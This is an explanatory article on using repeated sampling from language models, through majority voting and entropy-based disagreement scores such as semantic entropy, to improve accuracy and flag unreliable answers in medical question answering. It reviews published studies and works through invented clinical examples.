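# Self-consistency voting and answer disagreement as uncertainty signals in medical AI

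## How repeated answers become a vote and an uncertainty score

Self-consistency voting and answer disagreement both involve asking a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same question several times and comparing the answers. Voting returns the most common answer, in the hope that it is right more often than a single answer would be. The other method measures how much the answers differ and treats wide disagreement as a warning that the answer may be unreliable. Researchers have tried both on medical material, mostly examination questions and radiology cases. If disagreement could identify a system's weak answers, the system could withhold them and send those questions to a doctor, which is called deferral or abstention.

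### Why the answers vary

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects everything after it, so two runs on the same question can follow different lines of reasoning and recommend different drugs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Higher values give less likely tokens a better chance, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

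A temperature of 0 should therefore produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its total. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text diverges from there. Users cannot control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

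Repeating a request at temperature 0 can also produce different completions on models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested two small downloadable models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, as clinical agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks in a record system as well as answering questions. The researchers sent each request 20 times at temperature 0. All 20 completions were identical when nothing else was running, but with other traffic on the server, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one completion. The differences were in wording and did not change the clinical order.

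For measuring disagreement, the deliberate randomness matters far more than these accidents, and researchers usually sample at temperatures between 0.5 and 1. Hospitals may not be able to choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers switching to newer Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default, so a team using either model cannot reproduce a published method that depends on another value. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, does not help measure disagreement, because five runs with the same seed amount to a single draw repeated.

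### One set of samples, two results

In an invented example, a clinician asks which oral anticoagulant to give a patient with a mechanical mitral valve, and the system collects ten complete answers, or samples. Seven are warfarin, two are apixaban and one is dabigatran. The vote returns warfarin, which is the standard treatment. Agreement, the share of samples that match the most common answer, is 0.7. A clinician who had asked only once would have had about a three in ten chance of getting apixaban or dabigatran instead.

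Agreement ignores how the remaining three answers fall. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, illustrate the gap with two sets of five answers, AAABB and AAABC. Both have an agreement of 60%, but the second is more scattered. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread, separates them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

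Here pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer i. Entropy is zero when all samples give the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly over more options. For the anticoagulant question, the entropy using natural logarithms is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80.

The unit of entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. The same ten answers have an entropy of 1.16 bits in base 2 and 0.35 in base 10.

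| | Natural logarithm | Base 2 (bits) | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Ten samples, all different | 2.30 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| A cut-off of 0.3 in base 10 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| A cut-off of 0.6 in base 10 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 0.60 |

Researchers use different logarithm bases to compute entropy. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, use base 10. They put each radiology question to a model 15 times and withheld the answer when entropy exceeded 0.6 or, under a stricter rule, 0.3. The warfarin answer, at 0.35 in base 10, passes the 0.6 cut-off and fails the 0.3 one. A reader who calculated its entropy in natural logarithms would get 0.80 and, comparing that with the 0.6 cut-off, would wrongly withhold the answer. Han and colleagues use bits, while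 Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, use natural logarithms. Some papers leave the unit unclear. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group free-text answers by meaning before computing their spread, but they write "ln" in one formula and "log" in the formula for their own score.

The maximum entropy also depends on the number of samples. In base 10, it is 1.00 for ten samples and 1.18 for fifteen, so a fixed cut-off is not equally strict for both. Han and colleagues divide the entropy by its largest possible value for a question with k answer options, which cancels out the base, and subtract the result from 1. With five options, the 7, 2 and 1 split scores 0.50, AAABB scores 0.58 and AAABC scores 0.41. This method needs a fixed list of options, which a clinician's free-text question does not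 have.

Studies also differ in which answer they grade. Han and colleagues grade the answer that wins the vote when they test agreement or entropy. Farquhar and colleagues, and later Wienholt and colleagues, grade one extra answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, and use the varied samples only to measure the spread. Evidence that entropy can flag errors may therefore come from studies that took no vote.

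### Judging an uncertainty score

A disagreement score is useful if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Another invented example, in which a system answers ten questions by vote, illustrates the usual measurements.

| Agreement | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Four wrong and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer has lower agreement, and so higher uncertainty, in 13 pairs. The two answers tie in seven, and the correct answer has higher uncertainty in four. The AUROC is therefore (13 + 3.5) / 24, or about 0.69. An uninformative score would get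 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If one reads agreement as confidence, the gaps in the table are 0.25, 0.03 and 0.17, and their weighted average is 0.16. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). As with the expected calibration error, lower is better. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum being averaged if it is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong. The Brier score for the ten questions is 0.24.

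The calibration error and Brier score are not enough without the AUROC. A system that gave all ten answers a confidence of 60% would have a calibration error of zero, since six of the ten are correct, and a Brier score of 0.24, the same as before. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would not help in choosing which answers to check.

The opposite failure is also possible. If a system attached 95% to each of the six correct answers and 85% to each of the four wrong ones, every wrong answer would score below every correct one. The AUROC would be 1, and a cut-off at 90% would catch all the errors. But a clinician who read "85%" as the chance that an answer was correct would be relying on answers that were always wrong, and the expected calibration error would be 0.37. With enough past cases whose answers are known, a hospital could convert these scores into accurate percentages, but rescaling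 that keeps the scores in the same order cannot fix a poor ranking.

Han and colleagues found a mild example of this in real data from 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases, each sampled 20 times. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, plain agreement ranked the answers slightly better than the entropy-based score (AUROC 0.790 against 0.779) but was less well calibrated (expected calibration error 0.168 against 0.119). The confidence intervals overlap widely, so either difference could be due to chance.

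A hospital choosing a cut-off would face a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions the system answers instead of deferring, and selective risk, the error rate among those it answers. In the table, a system that answered only when all samples agreed would have a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 25%. If it also accepted an agreement of 0.7, coverage would rise to 70% and selective risk to 29%. If it answered every question, selective risk would rise to 40%.

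Wienholt and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 706 radiology questions. It was right on 51.7% when it answered all of them. Under the stricter cut-off, it answered 334, a coverage of 47%, and was right on 76.3% of those, a selective risk of 23.7%. This halved the error rate but left more than half the questions for someone else to answer. A stricter cut-off does not always lower the risk. On one group of CT images, GPT-4o was right on 37.9% of the 29 questions it answered under the looser cut-off and on 20% under the stricter one, though it answered only five questions there.

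### Arbitrary and reproducible errors

Four answers in the table were unanimous across samples, and one of them was wrong. No cut-off on agreement could separate it from the three correct ones, and neither could entropy, which is zero for all four.

Repeated sampling can expose an error only if the answer changes from run to run. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the G12C mutant of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly names the G12D mutant. They call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that is also arbitrary because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Several runs will usually reveal the variation.

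Wang and colleagues report a question on which all eight of the model's samples gave the same wrong answer. A patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough producing pus and a new shadow on the lung, and the question asks for the most likely microbe. The correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, but every sample named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. In each explanation, the model reasoned as if the patient had caught pneumonia in the community and gave no weight to the week in hospital. Agreement was 1 and entropy was 0, the same scores as for a question the model had answered correctly eight times. Farquhar and colleagues attribute such consistent mistakes to other causes, including common misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and state that their method does not address them.

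The line between the two kinds of error is less sharp than the examples suggest. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of general and scientific questions, counts a wrong answer as "self-consistent" only if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as the answer at temperature 0. A single sample with a different meaning moves the error into the other category, so the count depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer on 95% of runs, eight samples will all agree on it about two times in three, while fifteen will all agree less than half the time. A wrong answer that appears on nearly every run is reproducible for practical purposes, even if a longer series would include an exception.

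Rewording the question does not always expose a wrong answer. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Google's small Gemma 2 model on 200 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with each question phrased five ways. On 77 of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option every time.

Between the two extremes, the vote can be wrong while the entropy is still high enough to trigger a warning. If seven of the ten samples in the anticoagulant example had named apixaban and two had named warfarin, the vote would have returned the wrong drug. The entropy would still have been 0.80, because it doesn't depend on which answer leads, and a system that deferred at that level would have sent the question to a clinician.

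### Three positions

Supporters of voting argue that correct answers tend to recur while many errors are scattered, so returning the most common answer makes the system more accurate. Supporters of flagging disagreement argue that the spread of answers is more useful than the most common answer, because it shows which answers a clinician should check before anyone acts on them. Sceptics argue that agreement among samples from one model is weak evidence, because the samples share that model's systematic errors, and that a unanimous answer may reassure a clinician when it needs checking.

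A system can use repeated answers both to vote and to flag uncertain questions. Sceptics agree that scattered answers are a bad sign, but dispute how far the signal can be relied on. That depends on how well disagreement predicts error on clinical questions, and on how many errors recur across samples. It also depends on whether other models, or a discussion among several, would add independent evidence or only more agreement; *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports the second outcome on medical questions. Flagging also helps only if the clinician who receives a deferred question catches the error. Every extra sample adds expense and delay, which is hard to justify if a score from a single run would do nearly as well.

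## The case for voting to improve accuracy

Supporters of voting expect correct answers to recur because several sound lines of reasoning usually lead to the correct answer to a hard question, while mistakes vary and can lead to different wrong answers. For example, one run might arrive at pulmonary embolism because the patient has just taken a long flight, and another because of the blood gases. A run that misreads a laboratory value might arrive at pneumonia, and one that overlooks the flight might arrive at heart failure.

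### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built a method on this idea. It has three steps:

1. The prompt gives the model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that the model reasons before it answers. This is chain-of-thought prompting.
2. The software draws several complete samples at a temperature above 0. Each run starts afresh, with no access to the others.
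3. A program picks out the final answer from each sample, sets the reasoning aside and returns the most common answer.

As a formula, the result is

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The formula selects the answer with the most votes, even if they are not a majority.

One of the paper's examples is a school problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. The rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. When the model always took the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

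Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems and from 85.2% to 88.7% on a set of science questions. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples.

Weighting the votes has not helped much. Wang, Wei and colleagues also weighted each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to the sample, and got 74.1% on the mathematics problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. None was significantly better than a plain count. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

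Self-consistency needs answers that a program can match. Numbers and option letters are easy to match, but a free-text diagnosis may read "heart attack" in one sample and "myocardial infarction" in the next. Long lists of possible answers may also make voting less effective. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) tested groups of 20 voters on 1,500 diagnosis cases with more than 100 possible diseases, and voting gained only 1.8 points over the best single model. The paper attributes the small gain to votes scattering across so many options. Scattering is harmless, though, as long as the right diagnosis still gets more votes than any other.

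### The arithmetic and its ceiling

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. The chance that a vote over n samples is right, for odd n, is the chance that more than half of them are:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

If five independent samples each have a 60% chance of being correct, the chance that exactly three are correct is 34.6%, four 25.9% and five 7.8%. A majority vote is therefore right 68% of the time, against 60% for a single sample. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. The theorem also shows that extra votes make the result worse when each sample is less than 50% likely to be correct.

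| Chance that one sample is right | Where the wrong answers fall | Five votes right | Eleven votes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All on one other option | 68% | 75% |
| 0.4 | All on one other option | 32% | 25% |
| 0.4 | Evenly over three other options | 51% | 63% |

The last row, which assumes that the program breaks ties at random, is the supporters' best case. The model is wrong more often than right, yet voting helps because no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point with a model that is right only 30% of the time. It also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which is true only for questions whose most common answer is right.

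As the number of samples grows, the vote on each question converges on the answer the model is most likely to give. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct, and more samples cannot raise it beyond that limit.

A model's average accuracy on single answers does not show how accurate it would be with many votes. For example, two hypothetical systems each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an average accuracy of 70%. The first is right 85% of the time on 80 questions and 10% of the time on the other 20. With enough votes, it gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 80%. The second is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 40% of the time on the other 40. With enough votes, its accuracy falls to 60%, because it gains 6 correct answers on the 60 easier questions but loses the 16 it would have got by chance on the 40 harder ones.

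*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured such losses question by question for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because some questions gained a great deal, a few of them as much as 66 or 70 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points.

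These percentages make voting look more harmful than it was because they count every loss, however small. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most ten percentage points. The models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Still, a clinician asks about one patient at a time, and the average gain doesn't help if voting lowers accuracy on that patient's question.

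Voting only on the questions where it helps would avoid the losses, but those questions are hard to identify in advance. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight samples agreed on it and otherwise took a vote over 64 samples. The rule saved samples but did not avoid the losses, as Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as when voting on every question.

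### Voting in medical systems, 2022 to 2023

Google researchers applied self-consistency to medical exam questions within a year of the method's publication. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) tested it on Flan-PaLM, the general model that they adapted to medical questions to make Med-PaLM. Voting over 11 reasoned samples per question raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, from 60.3% to 67.6%, which was then a record.

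On two other benchmarks, voting had mixed effects. Compared with a single reasoned answer, which isolates the effect of the vote, it raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and lowered it by 2.0 on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. PubMedQA has only 500 test questions, so the loss amounts to ten of them and could be chance. The paper instead compares voting with answers that the model gave without writing out its reasoning. That comparison shows a smaller gain on MedMCQA (1.1 points) and a larger loss on PubMedQA (3.8 points), because reasoning alone lowered accuracy on both.

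Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, used a more elaborate method, which *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) calls ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 reasoned answers. It then receives the question again with all 11 answers and writes a new explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common of the 33 answers is the final one. Plain voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share. In principle, ensemble refinement could, because the model reads all 11 answers and can choose the one with the better argument even if only two of them give it.

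On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, 83.7% with reasoning and a vote over 11 samples, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. Refinement beat the plain vote on eight of the nine benchmarks, but it used 44 model calls per question instead of 11, so some of its advantage may come from the additional votes. The four-point gain from 79.7% to 83.7% can't be attributed to voting alone either, because that step also added written reasoning. The comparison is cleaner on PubMedQA, where a single run with an improved prompt scored 79.8% and a vote over 11 runs with the same prompt scored 81.8%, a difference of ten questions.

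Medprompt, a method from Microsoft researchers, applied voting to OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model without special medical training. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes the method's three parts. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt as examples. GPT-4 writes the reasoning for these examples, and the software discards any whose reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Finally, GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software picks the most common answer.

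Shuffling the options counters a bias that repetition alone would leave in place: language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, regardless of the content. Suppose an unsure model favours option A. If option A is the same drug on every run, that drug gains extra votes each time and may win. When the order changes between runs, the extra votes are scattered across different drugs, and voting can remove the error. Shuffling does not correct errors in the model's medical knowledge, because these favour the same wrong drug wherever it appears in the list.

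Medprompt reached 90.2% on MedQA, the first result above 90%. Its developers added the components one at a time and attributed 2.2 points to shuffling and voting combined and 3.4 to the written reasoning. Adding the components in a different order would have divided the gains differently. Increasing the votes from 5 to 11 and the examples from 5 to 20 added only 0.4 points.

| Model | Benchmark | Votes | Change in accuracy from voting |
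|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM (2022) | MedQA | 11 | +7.3 points |
| Flan-PaLM (2022) | MedMCQA | 11 | +4.0 points |
| Flan-PaLM (2022) | PubMedQA | 11 | −2.0 points |
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | PubMedQA, improved prompt | 11 | +2.0 points |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt (2023) | MedQA | 5, shuffled | +2.2 points |

### What voting adds now

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the same examinations. With a plain prompt and a single answer, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 using all of Medprompt. Two of Medprompt's three parts were no longer useful, because the model already reasoned without prompting and adding worked examples lowered its MedQA score. The third part, voting over shuffled options, still raised accuracy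 on every benchmark in the study.

o1-preview's 96% accuracy on MedQA left little room for improvement. It missed about 51 of the 1,273 questions, and the researchers suspected that it had reached the limit of the dataset, since some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Voting cannot improve the score on questions whose marked answer is wrong.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report small gains from voting. *MMedAgent-RL* (2025) reports that a vote over three answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, from 60.9% to 62.0% on five sets of medical image questions. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* tested three downloadable models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. On MedQA, a vote over five answers was 0.8 to 4.7 points more accurate than a single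 reasoned answer. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested seven downloadable models on five medical datasets and found that a vote over ten answers raised accuracy by only 0.15 points.

Few medical studies have tested voting with the strongest reasoning models. The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues tested three such models from late 2025 and the older GPT-4o, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved significantly with voting.

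The gains from voting depend partly on whether the model reasons before each vote. *O1 Replication Journey* (2025) found that voting helped Qwen2.5-72B more on MedQA when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the original idea of self-consistency, since a model that answers directly has no written reasoning to vary between samples.

Voting tends to add fewer points for better models because it makes a large difference only on questions where a model's answers vary considerably between runs. If a model is right on 97% of runs of a question, five votes make it right practically every time, but that adds only three points. Five votes will also almost never correct a wrong answer that the model gives on 97% of runs. As models improve, their answers vary this much on fewer questions, and more of the remaining errors may be reproducible. Even a small model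 can have many such errors. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues found 100 wrong answers among the 746 MedQA questions on which all eight samples agreed.

Althoubi separated the two effects with Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. The comparison covered two sizes of the model and five benchmarks, none specifically medical, with eight samples per question. With reasoning on, the model was right in fewer than half of its samples on 14% of questions, compared with 37% with reasoning off, so far fewer questions were at risk of a wrong vote and voting had less to correct. But the remaining errors were more alike, which makes voting less able to correct them. On GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 65% to 77% in the smaller version and from 61% to 74% in the larger one.

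Althoubi's results also suggest that percentage-point gains understate the value of voting for strong models. Across eight models, voting raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models made far fewer errors without voting, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

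The same is true of a result from law. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting over five answers raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible and notes that GPT-5 usually chose the same wrong option all five times on the questions it still missed. But the vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none. In a medical system, reducing wrong answers from 27 per thousand to 10 would be worthwhile. It is uncertain whether voting would help this much on medical questions, since neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on the ultrasound cases, where both still made many errors.

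A hospital could check whether voting would help its own system before paying for many samples. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, two answers per question on a set of cases with known outcomes are enough to set upper and lower limits on the accuracy of voting with any number of answers. Voting can change nothing if the two answers always match, but the more often they differ, the more it could raise or lower accuracy. Liu tested the method on two general language benchmarks, where it distinguished settings with a worthwhile gain from those with little room for improvement. The method does not yet cover questions with more than two possible answers, so it cannot be applied to most of the medical examinations on which researchers have tested voting.

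## The case for flagging disagreement

Voting returns only the winning answer, so a clinician cannot tell whether it won all ten votes or only four. Supporters of flagging regard the vote split as the most useful product of repeated sampling, especially now that voting adds little accuracy for many models. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that when its samples disagree, a system could withhold its answer, look up sources or show the answer with a warning.

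In an invented example, a clinician asks what to give an adult with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and the system collects five answers.

| Sample | Answer | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adrenaline 0.5 mg, intramuscular | 0.6 |
| 2 | Epinephrine 500 micrograms IM | 0.4 |
| 3 | Inject 0.5 mg of adrenaline into a muscle | 0.5 |
| 4 | Adrenaline 0.5 mg, intravenous | 0.3 |
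| 5 | Chlorphenamine 10 mg, intravenous | 0.2 |

The first three answers are correct and mean the same thing, since epinephrine is another name for adrenaline. The fourth recommends injecting the same dose into a vein, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The fifth recommends an antihistamine, which does not treat the life-threatening part of the reaction. A vote would hide the fact that two of the five runs gave unsafe advice.

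### Comparing answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works for option letters but not for this advice, because no two of the five answers match word for word. A program that looked for exact matches would compute an entropy of 1.61 (in natural logarithms), the maximum for five samples, just as it would if the model had recommended five different drugs. Counting shared words does not work either. Samples 1 and 4 differ in one word, and that word makes the advice dangerous, while samples 1 and 2 have no words in common.

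Token probabilities alone do not solve the problem. "Naive" entropy, which uses the probability of each complete text, counts a split in probability between "adrenaline" and "epinephrine", two names for the same drug, the same way as a split between two treatments.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread of meanings instead. The 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues works as follows:

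1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. A second program takes pairs of answers and tests whether each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
3. The software puts answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or simply counts them.
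5. It computes the entropy of the groups.

The entailment test has to run in both directions. "Give intramuscular adrenaline" entails "give adrenaline", but the reverse does not hold because the shorter answer doesn't specify the route. The program also needs the question as input, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about the capital of France.

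The software compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers therefore take from 18 checks, if they all mean the same thing, to 90, if they all differ. A general language model or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment can do the checking. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. In the radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues, the model that wrote the answers also checked whether they matched.

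For the standard version of semantic entropy, the software first gives each sample s a score based on its N tokens:

p(s) = exp[(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. Averaging over the tokens keeps long answers from getting tiny scores merely because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. The share of each group C, and the semantic entropy (SE), are then

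P(C) = Σ p(s) over the samples in C, divided by Σ p(s) over all samples

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups

The discrete version uses the same entropy formula but replaces the probabilities with counts, where M is the number of samples:

P(C) = number of samples in C / M

The five anaphylaxis answers form three groups. The correct group scores 1.5, intravenous adrenaline 0.3 and chlorphenamine 0.2, for a total of 2.0. Their shares of this total are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, which give a standard semantic entropy of 0.73. By number of answers, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give a discrete semantic entropy of 0.95. The standard entropy is lower because the model gave the three matching answers higher probabilities than the other two.

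The discrete version of semantic entropy is useful in practice because it does not need token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. At normal settings, it performs nearly as well as the standard version. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) put more than 1,600 questions from British specialist examinations to GPT-4o, ten times each. At a temperature of 1, the standard version had an AUROC of 0.76 and the discrete version 0.75. At 0.2, where answers vary less, the figures were 0.71 and 0.67.

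Temperature can matter even more on other material. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used questions with known answers to find the best temperature for each model. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of a Qwen model's semantic entropy from 0.755, at a temperature of 1, to 0.849. In a test of a Llama model, AUROC stayed largely stable between 5 and 25 samples. Semantic entropy also generally worked better when the system's final answer came from the leading group of samples than when it came from a separate run, which is a reason to combine the warning with a vote.

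### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets, using 400 questions from each. One set, BioASQ, covers the life sciences, and the others cover trivia, Wikipedia passages, real Google searches and school mathematics. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered all five sets in single sentences, for a total of 30 combinations of model and question set. Some of the questions normally come with a passage, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes when they had them.

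| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own estimate that its answer is true, after seeing the other samples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Ten answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's past right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy outperformed naive entropy by ten points because it compares meanings instead of texts. Its results were similar across the model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81, and the discrete version did about as well as the standard one.

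One BioASQ question asks what the protein STARD10 does. The correct answer is that it transfers lipids. Llama 2's main answer was that it regulates a signalling pathway called mTOR. Further samples gave it a role in cell movement, in the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and in lipid metabolism. Each answer was fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. Semantic entropy was high, which correctly marked the answer as unreliable.

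Semantic entropy also needs no examples of past errors. The embedding regression classifier had to be trained on such examples, and it performed worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy therefore has a clear advantage when a hospital starts using a model in a new specialty, because the hospital has no record of the model's mistakes there.

The test has limits as evidence for medicine. BioASQ questions cover biomedical facts, not how to treat a particular patient. The models are from 2023 and much weaker than current ones. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it might become more competitive for very capable models. The AUROC figures also include errors that semantic entropy cannot detect because the model repeats them on every run.

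### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Clinical advice often runs to several paragraphs, and two good answers of that length rarely entail each other, because one may discuss side effects that the other omits. Regenerating each sentence does not help, because the new sentence may be about something else. Farquhar and colleagues found that in biographies, one version of a sentence might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

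Their solution is to break the text into separate claims and ask questions about each one:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

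For example, an AI-written letter might recommend apixaban 5 mg twice a day. One question would be what dose of apixaban the patient should take. If the three new answers were 5 mg, 2.5 mg and 10 mg, the entropy would be high, and the system could highlight the dose and leave the rest of the letter unmarked. Highlighting only the dose is more useful to a busy reader than a single score for the whole letter.

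Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True), which was slightly more accurate than discrete semantic entropy only after the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

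The questions are the main source of error. Some are badly targeted or miss an obvious aspect of the claim, which is why the method uses six. If all six questions about the apixaban claim were about the drug's purpose, the answers would agree and a wrong dose would get a low score. The method also has to generate 18 new answers per claim, and a letter may contain dozens of claims.

### Other measures of disagreement

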